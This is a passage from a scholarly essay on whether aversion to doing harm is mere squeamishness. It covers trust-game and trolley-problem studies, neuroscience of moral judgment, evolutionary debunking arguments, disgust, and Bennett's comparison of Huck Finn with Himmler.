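Later experiments used a trust game, in which the participant can send any part of a small sum to a partner. The experimenters multiply the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending a lot makes sense only if the partner is likely to be fair. The table gives the average share that participants sent, and *d* is the difference between averages, measured in standard deviations.

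| What the partner had judged | Participants | Sent if the partner was against killing | Sent if the partner was for it | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Pushing the stranger, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Diverting the trolley towards one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
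| Killing a trapped soldier before the enemy tortures him | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

The trapdoor result suggests that participants weren't only reacting to the violence of pushing. They had no clear preference when Adam could divert the trolley onto a side track, perhaps because he would not be using the one worker's body to save the others. In a larger experiment with 740 participants, 70% of those who read about pushing said they would choose the partner who was against it, while 64% of those who read about diverting would choose the partner who was for it.

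The soldier's case is the closest to Jim's, because the soldier begs his leader not to leave him to the enemy and Jim's captives beg him to shoot. The sheriff's victim has not agreed to be killed. Participants sent more money to a partner who would kill the soldier than to one who would not, although they rated the second partner as more moral. Perhaps, then, people do not distrust everyone who is able to kill for a good reason.

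Smart worried about people who lack squeamishness, but someone might do the useful act and still find it very hard. Everett and colleagues told 292 participants that their partner had found the footbridge decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought better of a partner who favoured pushing if he had found the decision difficult (*d* = 0.55), but this did not significantly narrow the gap in the money they sent.

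Other researchers have repeated the main result. FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets from 2017. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in China. In the first experiment, 159 participants with ten tokens each invested an average of 6.9 in a partner who opposed pushing the stranger, but only 3.7 in one who favoured it. In the second, with 346 participants, the gap was about 3.5 tokens for pushing and 1.2 for the trapdoor. People seem to apply the same standard to machines. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people expected AI advisers to make utilitarian decisions and trusted them less if they did.

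Another possible explanation for these results is that people trust those who agree with them. Most participants themselves opposed pushing the stranger. Everett's team considered this explanation and found that the minority who favored pushing usually trusted both partners equally. But in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) found a strong preference for like-minded partners. They wrote 32 versions of a dilemma in which a doctor can save a room of patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with a soldier in it.

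Bostyn and colleagues analysed answers from 930 people. Those who would sacrifice the soldier sent about 2.7 more credits, out of ten, to a partner who agreed with them than to one who didn't. The difference was about 1.5 credits among those who would not sacrifice him. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, partners who favoured it earned more trust overall. The researchers used variations on only one dilemma. They also excluded a third of their sample, mostly for failing a question that may have been confusing, though including these people did not change the main result. Chandrashekar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *In similarity we trust* (2025), after five studies of repeated dilemmas with 1,234 participants.

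Smart may still be right about the sheriff, since presumably few people would frame an innocent man and most would distrust someone who did. But the experiments don't show a general preference for squeamish people. Someone who thinks Jim should shoot may trust him less if he refuses.

They also don't show that the distrust is accurate. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (Capraro and colleagues, 2018) reports a trust game played with real money. Participants expected people who opposed the killing to be more trustworthy than people who favoured it, but the opponents were no more trustworthy. An earlier study described in the paper had a similar result for trust, although opponents of the killing did cooperate more in a game about contributing to a common fund. Everett and colleagues, however,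 cite research linking willingness to sacrifice one person for several with antisocial traits, and with less aversion to harming people when doing so serves no obvious greater good.

Trust games are a poor test of Smart's fear, which was about what a man capable of framing an innocent person might do under serious temptation. A volunteer who approves of pushing an imaginary stranger has not shown that he could actually harm someone.

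In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Molly Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested another reason to distrust consequentialists. If you are a consequentialist, I can't rely on you, because you might decide to break the rules in your dealings with me. This applies even if you are completely unselfish, since an incorruptible sheriff might still frame me if I were the most convenient scapegoat. PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* describes six studies of a related idea by Turpin and colleagues.

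### Williams on divided minds and ruling elites

In the second half of Smart and Williams, Williams argued that Smart could not consistently recommend squeamishness and remain an act-utilitarian. An act-utilitarian's distinctive claim is about which acts are right, and this matters mainly to people who are deciding what to do. So an act-utilitarian should ask which act will have the best consequences, and keep watching for exceptions to his usual rules. The more he acts without such thoughts, the less likely he is to notice the exceptions.

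Williams also doubted that anyone could "genuinely possess" an uncalculating trait while reassuring himself that it was for the best. Suppose Jim lowers the gun and tells himself that his horror is a valuable trait that gives the wrong result today. He no longer thinks his horror shows that shooting is wrong. It may still hold him back, but only as nausea would, so if he started with a scruple, the two-level view has turned it into squeamishness.

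Williams found a similar problem in Smart's account of praise and blame. Blame works partly because people think they deserve it. If they learn that their critic considered only whether blame would be effective, they will probably resent it and ignore him. The practice therefore depends on most people not understanding it. A man who accepts Smart's account will also find it hard to blame himself, because he knows he would be doing so only for the effect.

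Smart had imagined a utilitarian who lives among people with a morality of magical taboos. The utilitarian praises and blames them by their own taboos, since without these they might fall into moral anarchy. This reminded Williams of a colonial administrator. He thought a utilitarian elite governing people who did not share its beliefs would have to manipulate them, and would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to keep the system going. He and the economist Amartya Sen later called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism". Sidgwick had come close to it, since he thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet.

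Williams agreed that non-utilitarian dispositions can be useful, and gave a utilitarian argument for one of them. A utilitarian will take the least bad step that prevents something worse. An opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes, and the utilitarian has to respond each time, until both sides are far worse off. For example, a captain who learns that visitors will always shoot one captive to save the other nineteen can tie up twenty more people tomorrow. People who reliably stop short of what the utilitarian calculation requires have a better chance of containing such conflicts.

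Williams concluded that if it is best for few people or none to think as utilitarians, the theory makes no distinctive difference to how anyone lives. He left open whether this would show that utilitarianism was unacceptable, "or merely that no one ought to accept it".

### What utilitarians can answer

Parfit called a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people should stop believing it, and he thought such a theory could still be true. This defends utilitarianism as a standard, but it is little help to someone who already believes it and is wondering what to do about her own horror.

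Hare answers that Lena need not do both kinds of thinking at once. She can calculate on the committee and recoil in the interrogation room. Similarly, a recovering gambler may know that one lottery ticket would do him no harm and still refuse to buy it because he has decided never to make exceptions. Understanding the reason for this policy doesn't weaken it. But he never believed that buying a ticket was wrong in itself, so he has no such conviction to lose. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams objected that Hare's view artificially separates the theorist in a person from the self whose dispositions the theorist studies.

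How serious this is depends partly on what moral judgments are. If they are beliefs that can be true or false regardless of what anyone feels, Jim can be horrified and still believe that his horror is misleading him. People live with this kind of discomfort, as a nervous passenger does when he knows that the plane is safe. Smart can't give this answer because he thought that moral principles depend on our attitudes, and Jim's horror is one of those attitudes.

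Utilitarians have a better answer to the complaint about an elite. Hare thought ordinary people could think at both levels, though not all equally well. A government could publish its reasons for training police officers to find torture unthinkable, and the officers could read them and agree. Utilitarians need secrecy only if people lose a useful aversion when they learn why it is useful.

The trust experiments didn't test whether people would trust a partner who opposed pushing the stranger because he thought such opposition was a useful habit. The partner who opposed it always said that killing people was just wrong. If people trusted someone with the practical reason less, a utilitarian who wanted their trust would have a reason to keep her theory to herself, which is the lack of openness that Williams complained about.

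## What causes the aversion to doing harm, and whether the causes discredit it

Smart suggested that many anti-utilitarian feelings come from childhood conditioning, but he had no experiments to cite. Psychologists have since run many, mostly with the runaway trolley from the trust experiments. Most people say you should press a switch to divert the trolley towards one person, but most say you should not push the stranger off the footbridge. Each act kills one person to save five, so a utilitarian will want to know why the push seems so much worse.

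### The switch and the footbridge

Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, suspected that people react with strong emotion to the thought of pushing a man to his death but not to the thought of pressing a switch. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene et al. (2001) tested this by scanning the brains of 18 undergraduates, nine in each of two experiments, while they judged 60 dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than redirect an existing threat. Pushing the stranger and stealing one person's organs to save five others both counted as personal. The other moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert the trolley or keep the money from a lost wallet, counted as impersonal.

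Three brain areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion were more active when the students considered personal dilemmas. In the second experiment, Greene's team also timed the answers. Students took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, and there was no such difference for the other dilemmas. The team inferred that people who approve of the push must first overcome a feeling against it, much as people hesitate to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

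The timing result did not hold up. Kahane (2014) reports in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* that it disappeared when researchers, including Greene, used better dilemmas. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2009 and traced the effect to a few stories in which almost nobody approves of the harm, such as one about an architect who wants to push his unpleasant boss off a building. The students rejected these so quickly that the average time for all rejections fell.

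Kahane also thinks that Greene's comparison failed to separate utilitarian answers from counterintuitive ones. Pushing the stranger saves more lives, but most people also find it counterintuitive, and either fact might explain a difference in the brain. Kant's view that we must not lie even to prevent a murder is counterintuitive without being utilitarian, so cases like this can separate the two explanations. In 2012 Kahane and colleagues scanned people's brains as they judged cases of both kinds. They counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of 18 independent judges gave it without reflection. Most of the differences they found in brain activity depended on whether an answer was intuitive, and few on whether it was utilitarian.

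Studies of people with brain damage provide better evidence that emotion affects the judgment itself. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead that is important for normal emotional reactions. They compared these patients with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The three groups gave similar answers to impersonal dilemmas and agreed in rejecting harms that few people would defend, such as killing an unwanted newborn. But when a personal harm would save more lives, the six patients approved of it much more often than the others.

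*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such research, adds that these patients decide faster and sweat less while deciding. Similarly, *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites a study in which healthy people whose skin reacted more strongly to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm.

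The patients don't always choose as utilitarians would, and the damage seems to remove some moral understanding along with the aversion to pushing. It is therefore too simple to say that they reason like utilitarians because no feelings get in the way. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes how they behaved in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The patients turned down unfair offers more often than other people did, although accepting would have left both players better off. They also tend to judge acts by their results and ignore intentions, so they may see little wrong with a failed attempt to poison a colleague.

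Damage to the hippocampus, an area best known for its role in memory, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with such damage approved of life-saving harms less often than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal. In a drug study that Kahane mentions, reducing the physical arousal that goes with emotion made people more opposed to such harms, whereas we would expect it to make them less opposed if they were simply following a gut reaction.

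### What people are reacting to

Greene and colleagues tested variations of the footbridge case in 2009. About 31% of their participants approved of pushing the stranger by hand, and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole, so touching him made little difference. But 59% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by pressing a switch. They concluded that people object to "personal force", meaning that the agent moves the victim with his own muscles.

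Personal force is only part of the explanation, because people seem to mind it much more when the agent uses the victim as a means. In another version, the agent has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and on the way he will knock a man off to his death. This takes as much force as pushing the stranger, yet 81% approved. The difference is that the stranger's body stops the trolley, while this man's death plays no part in stopping it.

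In a study published in 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. Personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In Western countries it again mattered more when the victim was used as a means, but the evidence from the other two groups was inconclusive. The researchers found no strong connection between people's judgments and their individualism. The aversion to personal force is therefore unlikely to come only from a Western upbringing. It could still be learned, since parents everywhere teach their children not to push.

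### Pretended harm

None of this research separates distaste for performing an action from concern for the person it harms, because anyone who imagines pushing the stranger imagines both the shove and his death. To separate the two reactions, researchers need an action that feels violent but hurts nobody.

Cushman, Gray and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Some volunteers pretended to commit violent acts, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Improbable Research's *Be still my beating heart … smashed fingers, battered shins and fake murder* (2015) adds that they also slit his throat with a fake weapon and attacked a lifelike baby doll. They knew all of it was harmless. Others only watched, or did harmless things that took the same physical effort.

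Cushman and colleagues measured how much the volunteers' small blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed more in people who performed the pretend violence than in people who watched it or did the harmless tasks. People with stronger reactions were also less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma.

This experiment comes about as close as anyone has to measuring squeamishness in the narrow sense. The volunteers had no victim to pity and didn't believe they were doing wrong, but their bodies still reacted. It is hard to attribute this to the fake gun making them picture a real murder, because the people who watched could picture one too, and they reacted less.

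Miller and Cushman (2013) drew on this kind of evidence in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* to suggest that we condemn other people's violence partly because we would hate to perform it ourselves and partly because we feel for the victim. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tested the idea with a questionnaire. Some items asked how upsetting it would be to see someone suffer, for example by falling down the stairs. Others asked about harmless but unpleasant actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, dislike of the harmless actions predicted people's answers to moral dilemmas better than dislike of seeing suffering did. In a fifth, the researchers varied both the action and the expected suffering, and each had a large effect of its own.

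Other studies give more weight to concern for the victim. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* examines people who have trouble recognising their own emotions and attributes their greater acceptance of sacrifice to weaker concern for others. The two explanations are compatible, since a person can dislike an action and also pity its victim.

They can also pull in opposite directions. A man who cannot bring himself to give his dying dog a lethal injection may prolong its pain out of distaste for the act, while a vet who gives the injection without flinching may care more about the dog. Jim is in a similar position:

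| | Distaste for the action | Concern for the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing an actor with a stage knife | Against | No one is harmed |
| Pushing the stranger | Strongly against | Against, for his sake, but in favour for the sake of the five |
| Jim shooting a captive | Strongly against | Mostly in favour, since this man will die anyway and nineteen others could live |
| George taking the job | Weak, because the work looks like any other chemistry | Against the weapons, though his rival would develop them faster |

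The squeamishness charge would be fair if Jim's horror were only like that of the volunteers with the fake gun. The experiments can't show that it is, because Jim, unlike the volunteers, may think he would be doing something wrong.

### Do people who accept the sacrifice care more about others?

Bartels and Pizarro (2011), in *The mismeasure of morals*, gave 208 students several personality questionnaires and a set of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Students who more often endorsed the sacrifice scored higher on psychopathic traits, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and on a measure of the sense that life has no meaning. A utilitarian might hope instead that people who would push the stranger have overcome their distaste out of concern for the five.

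In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) looked more directly for signs of concern, using four online studies in the United States. Participants judged dilemmas like the footbridge and filled in a questionnaire on callous and selfish traits, with items such as "I am not concerned about the losers". The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection.

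| People | What the researchers compared with accepting the sacrifice | Result | Link with callous traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | Tolerance of dishonesty in business, such as padding expenses | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 283 | Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| 190 | Belief in duties to the distant poor and to future generations | 0.01, not significant | None found |
| 232 | Putting the greater good before oneself, one's family or one's country | None found | 0.32 |

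These correlations are small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in imaginary donations, and even the link with callous traits accounts for at most about a tenth. So most people who would push the stranger are not psychopaths, but they showed no sign of caring more than others about strangers in need.

The fourth study offered participants a real bonus of up to a dollar, which they could keep or give to an effective charity. The amount they gave was not significantly related to their answers about sacrifice or the greater good, or to their callous traits. Kahane and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the sums may have been too small to be informative, since 41% of participants gave nothing.

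People's willingness to sacrifice also depends on who benefits and who is harmed. Participants in the second study endorsed more killings when these would also save their own lives. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites research in which it mattered whether the victims were foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives. A strict utilitarian would give everyone's life equal weight.

One problem with these studies is that a person can approve of the push because he cares about five lives or because he doesn't much mind killing. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published a way to tell these apart, which compares harms that would do the most good with harms that would not. Let *U* be the chance that someone decides by the results, and *D* the chance that aversion to harm makes him refuse when he doesn't decide by the results. If neither happens, he accepts the harm. He therefore rejects

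- a harm that does the most good with probability (1 − *U*) × *D*
- a harm that does not with probability *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the first probability from the second gives *U*, and *D* then follows. Suppose Ann and Ben each reject 40% of the harms that would save more lives. They look equally utilitarian, but Ann rejects 90% of the pointless harms and Ben only 45%. Ann's *U* is therefore 0.5 and her *D* is 0.8, while Ben's *U* is 0.05 and his *D* is about 0.42. Ann is strongly averse to harm but often decides by results, while Ben pays little attention to results and is only mildly averse to harm.

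In Conway and Gawronski's studies, people with a higher *D* had more empathic concern. Giving participants a distracting second task lowered *U* but not *D*. In 2018 Conway, Greene and two colleagues used the method to reply to Kahane's group. They argued that accepting a sacrifice does partly express concern for the greater good, and that the usual way of scoring answers hides this by counting people like Ann and Ben together.

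*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* treats willingness to harm and impartial concern as two separate parts of a utilitarian outlook. It describes people who gave a kidney to a stranger, the kind of sacrifice utilitarians admire. These donors were better than other people at recognising fear in faces, which psychopaths tend to be bad at, and similar altruists had more empathic concern. Few people may therefore be both impartially kind and untroubled by doing harm.

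But these findings don't show that utilitarians are wrong about what to do. Paytas (2014), in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right*, defended utilitarianism against Bartels and Pizarro. A callous person may give the right answer for a bad reason, and Ben's answer about the footbridge is just as likely to be correct as Ann's identical one. The findings are a bigger problem for anyone who cites the character of people who would push the stranger as evidence that pushing him is right.

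### The debunking argument

Peter Singer thinks that the experiments help utilitarians in another way. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argued that they give us grounds for distrusting our reaction to the footbridge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reject the push but accept the switch because the thought of close-up violence sets off an automatic emotional reaction.
2. We have this reaction because our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could injure each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling.
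3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible recently.
4. So our reaction gives us no reason to think that the push is worse than the switch.
5. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one comes from reason and not from an evolved reaction of this kind.
6. So we should follow that judgment and push the stranger.

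Singer knew the brain research was preliminary, and he did not think facts about evolution could prove a moral conclusion by themselves. Like Smart, he allowed that we might not want to praise people who are capable of the right act.

Greene argued more broadly in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) that deontological philosophy is largely an attempt to find reasons for emotional reactions that people would have anyway. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary pictures, but unusual ones need manual mode. He argued that our moral feelings come from evolution, culture and personal experience, so we should rely on them less when we face a problem that none of these has prepared us for. He thought it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they led us to the right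 answers to such problems.

### Is the cause really closeness?

Singer's first step is partly true. Emotion and personal force both affect how people judge the footbridge case, but the variant in which a man gets knocked off the bridge shows that force alone doesn't explain their answers.

The argument runs into trouble when it is extended to moral reluctance in general. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker denied that closeness could distinguish deontological judgments as a class. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, agrees and calls the idea "ludicrous". Smart's desert-island promise involves no violence. A sheriff who frames an innocent man may do it by signing a false report, and George would be working on weapons for people he will never meet. If the argument succeeds, it discredits an aversion to hands-on harm, which is only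 a small part of what utilitarians want people to overcome.

Lenman describes Greene's target as a "squeamishness we feel about inflicting harm" at close range. He accepts that we should trust a judgment less when we find that such an impulse produced it. But, following Berker, he points out that we decide closeness is morally irrelevant by thinking about it, not by looking at brain scans. The argument that was supposed to replace moral intuition therefore depends on a moral intuition.

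Berker thought the argument depended entirely on the judgement that closeness is morally irrelevant. If closeness is irrelevant, we can see that without a brain scanner, just as a judge can see that a defendant's accent is irrelevant. This may slightly underrate the experiments. A judge who knows that accents don't matter can still learn from a study of sentencing that his own sentences depend on them. Someone can likewise learn from the trapdoor results that muscular effort influences him more than he realised. But the results also suggest that he cares whether the victim is used as a means, which he may think is relevant.

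### Does the cause discredit the belief?

Lenman points out that an evolutionary explanation doesn't always discredit what it explains. Evolution surely explains why people like sex, but few people like sex less after learning this. Evolution probably also explains why we admire courage and kindness.

Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, noticed that "explaining a belief" can mean explaining why someone holds it or explaining why what they believe is true. We might describe a woman's schooling to explain why she believes that the earth is round, but we need physics to explain why it is round. Similarly, the lack of close-range switches in the Stone Age may explain why people think the push is worse, but it was never meant as the reason the push is worse. So when Singer says that the age of a method of killing has no moral importance, his opponents can agree and still think that the two cases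 differ in some other way.

Tersman then offered Singer a better argument. If we can fully explain why people recoil from pushing the stranger without supposing that it is wrong, their reaction is not evidence that it is wrong. An eyewitness identification in a Swedish murder case had a similar weakness. After the prime minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, his widow picked a man out of a line-up, and a court convicted him. But she had heard beforehand that the suspect was an alcoholic, and he was the only person in the line-up who looked like one. That explains her choice whether or not he was guilty, so her choice was poor evidence against him, though this did not show that he was innocent. The appeal court acquitted him.

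Put this way, the argument doesn't assume that emotion is a source of error. Tersman doubted that it generally is, because we may need some empathy to notice what is at stake for other people. He accepted that a strong feeling can make a judgment harder to question. But we can't easily check how often moral feelings mislead people, whereas we can check a mountain guide's hunches about the weather.

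### Five deaths and one

The argument about the line-up applies to utilitarian judgments too, though Singer had tried to protect them. He admitted that "five deaths are worse than one" might itself be an intuition, but he called it a rational one. He doubted that evolution could have produced it, because natural selection gives us little reason to care about strangers just because they are human.

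Critics have offered several other explanations for the idea that everyone's good counts the same. Lenman cites the suggestion that early humans met outsiders so rarely that general kindness would have put them at little disadvantage, and might have evolved more easily than selective kindness. Singer had argued that our intuitions about suicide and abortion may be left over from Christianity, but Tersman pointed out that early Christians also taught that love should extend beyond family, tribe and even faith. If that history discredits a horror of suicide, it should equally discredit the idea that everyone's good counts the same. Another possible explanation is that people treat badness as a quantity, and so judge five harms to be worse than one.

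Tersman added that using reason to reach a belief doesn't make the belief reliable, since a clever person who believes in angels can reason carefully about how many would fit on the point of a needle. He concluded that the debunking argument, if we take it seriously, threatens every moral belief, including utilitarian ones. He disliked this conclusion but thought it might be true.

Guy Kahane reached a similar result in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). He argued that if evolution shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true, this undermines far more than the intuitions utilitarians want to reject. Evolution presumably also explains why we think pain is bad, a belief utilitarians need. He also pointed out that the argument assumes there are moral truths. Smart thought that moral principles express attitudes, so he could not object that a feeling fails to reflect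 the truth, only that he would rather act on a different feeling.

Singer's argument also has a gap at the end. Someone who refuses to push the stranger normally agrees that five deaths are worse than one, but denies that this settles what to do. Even if reason guarantees that judgment, it doesn't follow that only the number of deaths matters. Singer would answer that nothing else is left once we discount the feeling about close-up violence. But the person who refuses might think that the stranger has a claim not to have his body used to stop the trolley, and this claim would be just as strong if the stranger were dropped through a trapdoor instead of pushed.

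Greene's 2014 argument avoids some of these objections because it doesn't depend on a special theory of evolution. He claims only that feelings are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. That seems right in many cases. For example, people worry too little about slow, invisible dangers because they haven't learned from experience to fear them. But careful reasoning is also less reliable in unfamiliar situations, since there are few past results to check it against.

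It is also hard to say which situations are unfamiliar. The captain's offer to Jim is bizarre, but men with soldiers have long forced others to take part in killings. If experience has shaped human feelings about cruelty, it may have been experience of men like the captain.

### When repugnance was wrong

People who trust strong feelings have to explain why such feelings have sometimes been wrong. In 1997, a few months after scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, the American bioethicist Leon Kass published *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against cloning humans. Kass admitted that revulsion is "not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But in crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included father-daughter incest and eating human flesh.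 Kass thought we would not doubt someone's horror at these just because he could not fully justify it.

Kass's claim that repugnance expresses wisdom sounds like Williams's view that moral feelings are emotional expressions of a thought. But Kass was claiming more, since a thought can be false, and he needed some way of telling which of our repugnances are wise.

Many moral intuitions have proved unreliable. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. In 2021, 94% did. Many of those who disapproved in 1958 found such marriages revolting and would have said they simply knew that the marriages were wrong. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) defends the use of intuitions in ethics but accepts that some plainly come from social prejudice or self-interest.

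The philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticised Kass in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She drew on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who found that people refuse to drink juice after someone has dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. They know the insect is harmless, but they feel it has contaminated the juice. Nussbaum argued that disgust is mainly about contamination of this kind, and about our discomfort at being animals that decay and die. People then project this disgust onto others. They have described Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes as slimy, smelly or unclean, and used this to justify subordinating them.

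Nussbaum thought that indignation was a better guide than disgust, because it involves the belief that someone has wronged or harmed somebody, which other people can check. Indignation can be mistaken too, but we know how to argue about it. If a man is disgusted by his neighbours' marriage, there may be nothing to check except how he feels.

Kass might reply that some people are right to feel horror they can't explain. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people said at once that it was wrong. They offered reasons, withdrew them when they remembered the details, and stuck to their judgment. Singer took this as evidence that the reasons had never produced the judgment. Lenman, following the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, thinks people's disapproval is easier to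 justify than Haidt supposed. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but he took a risk he should not have taken, and the brother and sister may have done so too.

### Telling the trustworthy cases apart

One way to test a feeling is to learn what caused it and see whether we still trust it. Lenman imagines that he feels uneasy on hearing that someone often gives money to charity, and makes up a story about disliking do-gooders to explain it. He then learns that the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt have hypnotised him to feel disgust at the word "often". Any sensible person would drop the judgment. Lenman says he would also begin to doubt our belief that harming people is worse than failing to help them if he became convinced that powerful people had shaped it to suit themselves. But someone who learns that her hatred of cruelty began when she saw a boy torturing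 a cat has no reason to give it up, because it was caused by an instance of the cruelty she objects to.

Another test is to change the facts and see whether the feeling changes in the right way. The volunteers with the fake gun reacted although there was no harm, so that part of their reaction is no evidence of whether a real shooting is justified. A racist's disgust at a mixed marriage doesn't fade when he learns the couple are happy, but a signed consent form would satisfy the medical student who refused to cut.

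Jim could test his reluctance by imagining that the captain offers him a lever that will fire a rifle already pointing at one of the captives. If he finds that he could pull it without much distress, his horror was mainly about aiming and firing the gun himself, and he should be embarrassed to let nineteen people die for that. If pulling the lever seems just as bad, personal force doesn't explain his horror. He may then be reacting to killing a man, and that reaction is harder to dismiss.

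These tests can't prove that a feeling is right, and people can pass them by making false claims. A man disgusted by a mixed marriage may invent a harm to the children, and may sincerely believe in it. Someone else would have to check whether the children are worse off and, if so, whether the cause is the marriage or the neighbours who share his disgust.

George would be mixing chemicals in a laboratory, much as he did for his doctorate, so the research on personal force does little to explain his objection. A critic who wants to debunk his reluctance must find another cause, such as his friends' opinions, and show that he would have formed the same view whatever chemical weapons did to people.

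## Feelings that correct principles, and acts that are not weighed

Smart wanted general principles to correct our reactions to particular cases, but sometimes the reaction ought to correct the principle. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, described a boy whose feelings stopped him from acting on his bad principles.

### A conscience that deserved to lose

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with a runaway slave, whose name is also Jim. As they near the place where the runaway will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because the man belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. Then the runaway says he will save up to buy his wife and children, and that if he can't buy the children he will steal them. Huck is horrified and decides to paddle ashore and report him. He at once feels "light as a feather".

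As Huck sets off, the runaway calls him the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for escaped slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He thinks this was weak of him, saying he hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit".

Bennett pointed out that Huck's conscience gives him only reasons to turn Jim in, and that all he has against them is a sick feeling. It never occurs to Huck that slavery is wrong, or that nobody can steal a man because nobody can own one. He is squeamish in the strict sense, since he believes he ought to turn Jim in and cannot bring himself to do it, but telling him to get over his feelings would still be terrible advice.

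Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet argued that Huck's act wasn't praiseworthy, because he didn't believe he should help. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument.

Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and its concentration camps. In a speech about the murder of the Jews, Himmler told SS generals that most of them knew what it meant to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand. He praised them for going through with it while remaining "decent fellows". He wanted his men neither to turn into heartless ruffians nor to go soft and have nervous breakdowns. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor blamed on a division in his mind. Bennett thought that Himmler had a morality, though a wicked one, and that it overcame his sympathy.

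Arendt (1963), in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, explained how Himmler helped the killers overcome their sympathy for their victims. The killers were not sadists by nature, and the SS tried to weed out men who enjoyed the work. The problem for the SS was the "animal pity" that, in her account, normal people feel when they see physical suffering. Himmler turned this pity towards the self. Instead of thinking about the horrible things he had done to people, a man could think about the horrible things he had been obliged to watch and "how heavily the task weighed upon my shoulders", and so take his distress as a measure of his own sacrifice.

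Arendt also noted that most of the later killing was done in gas chambers rather than by shooting. She thought that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, was probably relieved by the change. This fits the evidence that people particularly dislike hands-on violence. An organisation can avoid that part of the aversion to violence by changing its methods, without making the victims any better off.

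Himmler's praise resembles the squeamishness charge. He told his men that their distress was real but that the task mattered more. Anyone can say this about any task, so overcoming an aversion is no sign of moral seriousness. A utilitarian can agree. Himmler said he cared whether Russians and Czechs starved only insofar as Germany needed them as slaves. Smart's benevolence extended to everyone, so he would have condemned the murders and helped the runaway. The two cases show that a feeling can be right when it conflicts with a principle, but neither principle was utilitarian.

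Bennett didn't think we should always act on sympathy, and he refused to give his own sympathies "a blank cheque". A mother whose sick child clings to her in terror may have to hand him over to the doctor. Bennett also thought that it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier who saw ghastly things there should not have let them turn him into a pacifist.

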